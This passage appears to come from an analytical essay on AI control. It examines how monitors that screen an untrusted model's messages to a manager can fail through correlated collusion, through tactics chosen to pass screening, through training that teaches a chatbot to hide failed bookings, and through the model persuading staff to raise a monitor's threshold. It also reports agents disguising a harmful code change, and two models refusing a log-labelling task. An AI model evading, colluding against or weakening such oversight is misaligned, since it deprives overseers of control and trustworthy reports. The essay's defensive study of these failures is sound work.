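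A buffer can easily meet several of these conditions. Each monitor can have a different job and read the message without seeing the others' verdicts. If a single objection is enough to hold a message, a manipulative message gets through only if no monitor objects, so one honest monitor can stop it. The drawback for the company is more false alarms.

Using more monitors seems to help. If each of ten monitors has a 50% chance of siding with a hostile model, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do so is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The company could then trust the group without having much trust in any one monitor.

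The reply is that copies and close relatives share goals, so their loyalties are not independent. Ten copies are as likely to be disloyal as one. Models from the same developer may be only a little better, because they often share training data and methods. Let c be the probability that something common to all the monitors turns every one of them, and suppose that otherwise each still has an independent 50% chance. The probability that all n monitors are disloyal is then

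c + (1 − c) × 0.5ⁿ.

With c = 20%, ten monitors give a probability of 20.1%, and adding more cannot bring it below 20%. The important number is c, and nobody has a good way to measure it. A company can estimate correlated errors with test messages, but a disloyal monitor may behave well on a test.

Critics of Drexler's view also argue that systems don't need the same goals to cooperate. Two very capable systems with different goals could both benefit from escaping human control and dividing the gains, and could perhaps predict each other well enough to do so without communicating. This objection is serious for systems much more intelligent than their overseers, who may be poor at anticipating what such systems could work out. It is weaker for present monitors reading messages about billing records. A system that cares about being caught also has a reason to stop cooperating if it expects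 another to report first, as Ann does with Ben.

Drexler's argument requires only that designers can build some groups of AI systems in which collusion fails. That seems to answer the claim that collusion is inevitable, but a company still has to find out whether its own monitors form such a group. Ten monitors from one developer, each with a different name and prompt, may meet Drexler's condition on numbers but not his condition on diversity.

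A weak trusted monitor adds more useful diversity because it is very unlikely to collude. Suppose it misses 20% of manipulative messages, independently of whether the other ten monitors are loyal. If there is a 20.1% chance that all ten are disloyal, the chance that they are all disloyal and the weak monitor misses a given manipulative message is 0.201 × 0.20, or about 4%. Adding an eleventh strong monitor from the same developer instead would leave the chance that no monitor flags the message at about 20%.

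## Does screening remove manipulation or redirect it?

The objection to screening is that an untrusted model pursuing a particular outcome will choose messages that pass the monitor and still sway the reader, even if the monitor is completely loyal. If the monitor blocks appeals to guilt, the model can try something else, and the finance manager is no safer if that works just as well.

### The best message that still gets through

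Let p be the probability that a blocking monitor passes a message, and e the probability that the message gets the model what it wants once the manager has read it. Without a monitor, the best the model can do is the largest e among the messages it could send. With a monitor, it is the largest product of p and e. Screening therefore lowers the best achievable result from

max e to max pe.

The figures in this table are invented:

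| Approach | Effect once read (e) | Chance of passing (p) | Result with a monitor (pe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt pressure | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| One-sided but true facts | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Plain advice | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without a monitor, the model would use overt pressure and succeed 50% of the time. With a monitor, a model that can switch tactics will use one-sided facts and succeed 38% of the time, a 24% reduction. A test that kept the model on overt pressure would overstate the reduction as 80%, because that tactic would succeed only 10% of the time.

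Making this monitor better at spotting pressure would not change the best result, which would still be 0.38 even if the monitor caught every case. To lower that to 0.10, the monitor would have to stop three quarters of the messages that use one-sided facts, and honest advisers also send many messages like that.

The outcome depends almost entirely on how well the model's second-best tactic works. If one-sided facts had an effect of only 0.15, the best result would fall to about 0.14, and screening would have removed most of the danger. The real values are unknown, but the weak link between manipulative cues and changed minds suggests that a model loses little by giving up the cues.

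A good reply is that facts work better for some requests than for others. The model can find more facts in favour of wider access if the corrections really need it. Suppose one-sided facts succeed for 40% of justified requests and 15% of unjustified ones. A monitor that forces the model to rely on facts then mostly lowers the success rate of unjustified requests, which is what the company wants. This works as long as the manager can find out what the model left out. For the particle accelerator, where the overseer can't follow the physics, a careful selection of true statements might support a bad design just as well as a good one.

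An advisory monitor doesn't stop messages, so its warnings have to lower e, the chance that the manager gives in. Suppose a warned manager gives in to either tactic 20% of the time. If the monitor flags 80% of overt pressure, and unflagged pressure works half the time, overt pressure succeeds in 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 26% of cases. One-sided facts succeed in 39%, so the model would still switch to them.

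The model must also have learned, or be able to predict, what the warden lets through. Wachowiak and colleagues didn't train their adversary against the warden, so the drop they measured in its success is closer to the result for a fixed tactic than to the result for a model that has adapted.

Being caught may also cost the model something. If a flagged message leads the company to investigate or replace the model, and the model minds this c times as much as it values the access, each approach is worth

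pe − (1 − p)c.

One-sided facts are then worth 0.38 − 0.05c to the model, and plain advice, which the monitor never flags, is still worth 0.10. Plain advice is therefore the better choice for the model only if c is above 5.6. If the monitor caught 20% of the one-sided messages instead of 5%, the threshold would fall to 1.1. A modest improvement in detecting subtle messages can therefore deter a model that would otherwise send them, provided that the model's objective counts being caught as a loss.

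### Filtering during training

The clearest demonstration of redirection is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to please users simulated by language models, which rated each reply. In every round, they trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

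The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In the first, users with problems such as gambling or drinking talked to a therapy chatbot and preferred it to endorse what they wanted to do. In the second, users asked whether to try something risky. In the third, they asked about politics and preferred answers that agreed with them. In the fourth, which is the most useful for thinking about monitors, the chatbot tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see.

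Users gave the chatbot poor ratings when it admitted that a booking had failed, and after training it often told them the booking had gone through. Before training, it had behaved almost entirely properly, apart from some of its advice about risky behaviour, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

The researchers then filtered the conversations before using them for training. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and vetoed those it judged harmful. They tried four versions: a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a harm score from 1 to 5 with a strict cut-off at 2, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them.

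The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in this weather. This made the user less likely to discover the failure and the filter less likely to flag the reply. In the table's terms, lying had a high e but the filter had cut its p, so training moved the model to the next best reply.

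Williams and colleagues hadn't expected the filter to do so badly here. The filter had access to the error message, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. The researchers changed the set-up several times and gave the filter more advantages than they had planned, without much success.

Filtering failed differently in the therapy and political conversations. GPT-4o-mini recognised most of the harmful replies there, and the conversations it let through were much milder than average. But the model trained on these borderline cases still learned to produce harmful replies. A filter can therefore remove nearly all the obvious examples and leave enough mild ones for a model to learn the harmful behaviour.

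Another result suggests that manipulation can shift between people as well as between tactics. When only 2% of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. In a variation where half the users were susceptible and only their favourite colour identified them, the model learned to give harmful encouragement to the users who liked red. A company that samples its model's messages across all staff could find them harmless on average while the model was manipulating one manager.

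Standard tests often missed the problem, with the trained models scoring no worse than the original on flattery and toxic language. Mixing in ordinary safety data throughout training, even as three quarters of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. A fall in the number of flags could mislead a company in the same way, because the model may have stopped manipulating or may have found a form of manipulation the monitor doesn't flag. To find out which, the company would have to check the decisions themselves, for example whether managers still grant more access than the tasks need.

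The experiment is limited because its users were simulated and its booking tool always failed. The researchers found that larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from user ratings, but even those are small by current standards.

The model in the experiment changed because its training rewarded whatever got past the filter. If a company installs a monitor but never retrains the model, the model can adapt only by working out what the monitor objects to. But if the company later trains the model on messages that the monitor passed and managers approved, it will recreate the experiment with real managers. The company could reduce this risk by keeping a second monitor out of training and comparing the two monitors' verdicts over time.

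### What has followed

No later study seems to have repeated the filtering experiment with a current model. The nearest recent evidence is the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which chatbots that had to hide their promotion lost about half of their lead over an ordinary search engine.

That is a substantial reduction, and it counts against the view that screening achieves nothing. But these chatbots were following instructions. A model that had learned to deceive through training might be able to conceal itself equally well while giving up less influence. Most of the lie detectors in *Did you lie?* were worse at catching models of this kind.

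People adapt to automated readers too. Investors increasingly use software to read the reports companies file with regulators. According to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), machine downloads of American annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, found that companies expecting more machine readers avoided words that algorithms count as negative. They did less to avoid words that appear only in lists of negative terms meant for human readers.

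To support the view that machine readers caused the change, Cao and colleagues looked at two events that made it easier for machines to read tone, a 2011 paper by Loughran and McDonald on negative words in finance and the 2018 release of the language model BERT. The version published in 2023 adds that the pattern is stronger among companies with more to gain from it. A company that replaces a negative word with a neutral one hasn't improved its business. But these companies may not have been trying to deceive anyone, and the finding concerns their wording, not whether investors made worse decisions.

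### When an intermediary improves the message

Redirection could also be useful, since a monitor might push a sender towards more informative messages. Economists have studied when an intermediary can do this.

The statistician David Blackwell showed that if the sender's behaviour is fixed, a fully rational reader never gains from having information removed. A reader who has the whole message can ignore part of it and decide exactly as they would have after screening, and they may also be able to use the part that the monitor would have removed. Suppose hostile models appeal to guilt in 30% of their messages and honest ones in 3%. One such appeal multiplies the odds that the model is hostile by ten, and a monitor that deletes the appeal removes that evidence.

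Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule out buffers, because it assumes a reader whom nobody can manipulate and for whom reading takes no time. Real managers have limited time and can't simply decide to ignore manipulation. A buffer is useful because of these limits, but the theorem shows that its benefit has to make up for some loss of information.

The other assumption, that the sender's behaviour is fixed, also matters. In 1982, Crawford and Sobel published the standard model of a sender who adapts. To apply it to the billing records, suppose the accounting model knows what share of the records it needs, θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The manager wants to grant exactly θ, but the accounting model wants θ + b, where b measures the conflict between them. Both know b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the share granted and the share it wanted.

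Suppose b = 0.2, so the model always wants access to an extra fifth of the records beyond what it needs. If the manager believed its requests, the model would exaggerate, so the manager can't rely on precise claims. A single message can at most separate needs below 10% from needs above it. The manager grants 5% after a "low" message and 55% after a "high" one. A model that needs exactly 10% wants 30%, which is halfway between the two grants, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Models that need less prefer "low" and models that need more prefer "high", so the manager can believe the message.

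The split is poor because a model that sends a "low" message gets so little. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) showed that random errors in transmission can help. Suppose an intermediary passes on every "low" message but randomly turns one "high" message in sixteen into "low". A "low" message now sometimes comes from a model with a high need, so the manager responds to it more generously. Models with modest needs then have less reason to exaggerate, and the dividing line can rise to 20%.

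In 100 cases, 20 models report a low need, with an average of 10%, and 80 report a high need, with an average of 60%. The intermediary changes 5 of the 80 "high" reports to "low". The manager then receives 25 "low" messages, with an average need of 20%, and 75 "high" messages, with an average need of 60%, and grants 20% or 60% accordingly. For a model that needs exactly 20%, the ideal grant is 40%, halfway between the two grants, so it does equally well with either message and the arrangement is stable.

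Blume and colleagues credit the idea to Roger Myerson, who described a sender with a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation they are in. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether the sender kept the pigeon or it got lost. In Myerson's example, this doubt makes communication possible where reliable messages would have failed, and both sides are better off.

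Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, worked out the best that any neutral intermediary can do in the Crawford and Sobel model. A mediator only makes recommendations, whereas an arbitrator's decision binds the manager. With b = 0.2, the results are:

| Arrangement | Share of records granted | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 50% | 0.083 |
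| One direct message | 5% or 55% | 0.061 |
| Mediator that adds noise | 20% or 60% | 0.053 |
| Arbitrator with a fixed cap | Whatever the model asks for, up to 80% | 0.029 |

The mediator reduces the error by about 12% compared with a direct message. A longer conversation might also improve on one message, but Goltsman and colleagues show that it can't match the mediator when b is between 1/8 and 1/2. A two-stage conversation does as well as mediation when b is below 1/8, and no mediator can get useful information from the sender when b is above 1/2.

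In this theory, a mediator that only relays or censors messages adds nothing, because the sender could have left out the same material itself. Most proposed monitors are censors, so they would not help a rational reader and can only protect a fallible one. The theory is also least helpful for the most dangerous models. A slightly biased adviser has some reason to share what it knows, but a hostile model that wants every record regardless of the task has a very large bias b, and the manager usually doesn't know the b of an untrusted model.

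The result about the arbitrator is more useful. The best binding rule grants the model what it asks for, up to a limit of 1 − b, without editing its messages. With b = 0.2, a model that needs less than 60% of the records gets 20 percentage points more than it needs, and any other model gets 80%. The manager will be tempted to subtract the extra 20 points, but the company has to prevent that because the model would then exaggerate more. If b is 0.5 or more, the best rule ignores the request and always grants the same share. For permissions, a firm limit that no message can change may therefore work better than a clever intermediary.

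Experiments give another reason for caution. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, pairs of people negotiated over how to share a resource, and each privately knew how strong they would be in a conflict. They were more sincere with a mediator than with each other, as the theory predicts. But they didn't reach peaceful agreements more often, even when the mediator was a computer running the optimal programme. The theory describes the best of several stable ways people could behave, and they won't necessarily settle on it.

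Adding noise would also be hard to justify at work, because a manager would have to accept a monitor that deliberately misreports some honest requests. But noise can arise without anyone designing it. Alonso (2022) cites a result by Ambrus and colleagues that passing messages through a chain of agents can sometimes work better than direct communication, when the agents vary their behaviour at random.

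### Making deception expensive

Unlike a relay or a censor, a monitor can produce evidence that a message is deceptive, which changes the sender's incentives. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) studies a sender who can lie and a detector that sometimes notices. Where the sender mixes truth and lies, it is more truthful when the detector is aggressive, meaning quick to raise an alarm, than when the detector is conservative. An aggressive detector also raises more false alarms. The company may find these worth accepting if the alarms change what the model writes, a benefit that comparing error rates on a fixed set of messages would miss.

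*Truth and Deception* (2026) describes a related model in which, when deception becomes more costly, the sender's messages become more informative, but readers' beliefs also respond to them more strongly. This response is reasonable because the messages are better, but it gives any remaining distortion more influence.

In the earlier table, this would appear as a higher e for messages that pass. If the manager trusts screened messages more, one-sided facts might succeed 45% of the time once read instead of 40%, which would raise the best result from 0.38 to 0.43. If e rose to about 0.53, the monitor would have no benefit. A monitor that only looks for cues seems unlikely to create that much extra trust, but over-reliance on automated checks is common enough that a company should measure it.

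### The monitor is a reader too

So far, we have treated p as fixed for each kind of message. But the monitor has to read a message to judge it, so a model might also influence the monitor's judgement. Researchers have deliberately misled monitors in tests. Monitors may also adopt a model's point of view without anyone trying to mislead them.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes this problem in an investigation of real misconduct by AI agents. Three investigators had about 1,300 records to read, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word. They delegated much of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents of their own. These AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the computing for the investigation cost roughly $400,000. Hall and Thompson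 report that OpenAI had raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the final visit.

METR found that the analysts would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose record they were reading. In one case, an agent had given a harmful change to another organisation's software an innocent-looking description. The analyst that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analyst to review the behaviour, the second analyst suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the owner might have too.

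METR saw no sign that either analyst had understated the deception on purpose, although it couldn't rule out collusion or deliberate lying elsewhere in the analysis. A simpler explanation is that an agent's record contains the agent's reasons for everything it does, and few of anyone else's. Similarly, a monitor that reads a long conversation between the accounting model and the manager will see the model explain many times why it needs the records, and may see no other account of why.

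The investigators worried that they had been affected too. They couldn't read most of the records closely enough to check the summaries, so the analysts' choice of episodes probably influenced the investigators' impressions. METR thinks the summaries may have been too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, or may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. A monitor that summarises messages for a manager could pass on a model's point of view in the same way, even if it deletes every manipulative sentence.

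Some mistakes had nothing to do with sympathy. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of data. Better instructions helped somewhat, but METR still believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. However, METR also thinks a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

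This is one team's experience with one model, and METR didn't measure how often the problem occurred. The analysts were also summarising very large records, whereas a buffer's monitor usually judges a single message. The case is still a useful warning because the investigators were experts who knew the analysts might be unreliable, yet they took some time to notice several of the errors.

### Resetting, copying and testing

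Defenders of automated monitors can reply that a monitor is much easier to protect than a person. A model can spend a year learning what flatters or worries a manager, whereas a company can reset its monitor after every message and test it thousands of times. If 1 in 1,000 test messages exposes a weakness, 3,000 random tests have about a 95% chance of finding it. A manager who spent five minutes on each message would need 250 hours to take the same tests, and would learn or tire along the way.

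The critics reply that every copy of the monitor has the same weaknesses. Ten managers will probably be fooled by different things, so a message that persuades one may make another suspicious. But if a message gets past one copy of a monitor, something very similar will probably get past all of them. METR's second analyst ran on the same model as the first, and its review was more lenient than the first's.

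A monitor's average miss rate can hide a kind of manipulation that it rarely catches. Suppose a company tests two monitors on equal numbers of five kinds of manipulation, and each misses 20% overall. The first misses a fifth of every kind. The second catches every example of three kinds, misses 5% of the fourth and misses 95% of the fifth. A model that settles on the fifth kind will get past the second monitor nearly every time. The company should therefore look at each monitor's worst result for any kind of manipulation as well as its average. It can only test the kinds it has thought of, and an untrusted model may use others.

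Copying helps the defence in one respect, because a correction to the monitor reaches every copy at once, faster than any company could correct ten managers. Whether the defence has the advantage overall therefore depends on who finds a weakness first and how long it remains unfixed. The company has the advantage before the monitor goes into use, because it can test the monitor as much as it likes and the watched model can't. Afterwards, each refusal the model sees gives it some information about what the monitor objects to. Sending refusals back to the agent, as Anthropic's check does, is sensible for honest mistakes but would be riskier with a hostile model.

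A monitor that starts afresh, however, can't detect that today's modest request completes a series that began last month, or that the model has tried four versions of the same argument. A company can log the messages and give the monitor the relevant ones, but then the monitor is again reading a long, one-sided record. A short list of past requests and decisions, without the model's arguments, would partly avoid this problem.

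### The people who configure the monitor

People choose the monitor, write its instructions, set its threshold and decide who sees its flags. An untrusted model that can't get a message past the monitor may do better by persuading these people to change it.

A model might not need to manipulate managers to weaken the monitor. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, 86% of the monitor's flags were wrong. The model could truthfully point this out and recommend a higher threshold. A threshold that cut false alarms from 495 to 99 would also cut catches from 80 to 56, so the number of manipulative messages getting through would more than double, from 20 to 44. The change would sound reasonable and wouldn't look like a request for access.

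The person who writes the monitor's instructions also decides how to word them, which may affect which models will do the task. Hall and Thompson wanted to test two more models as auditors, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. The researchers suspected that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but kept the original so that they could compare their results with METR's. That was a sound choice for a study, but a company that did the same with its monitor would be ruling out two models because of how it had phrased the task, perhaps without realising it.

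The people who configure the monitor have some protection that the finance manager lacks. They make few decisions, usually have no deadline, and can test a proposed change on messages already known to be honest or manipulative. In the example, such a test would reveal the loss of 24 catches, which the model left out of its argument about false alarms, but only if the test messages included subtle as well as obvious manipulation.

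A company could also have the threshold set by someone who doesn't work with the watched model or ask it for help with the monitor's instructions. This is harder in a small firm, where the finance manager may have installed the monitor and now find its interruptions annoying. The model can still report false alarms, since it may well be right about them, but someone who hasn't read its argument for a higher threshold should check a sample before anyone changes the setting.
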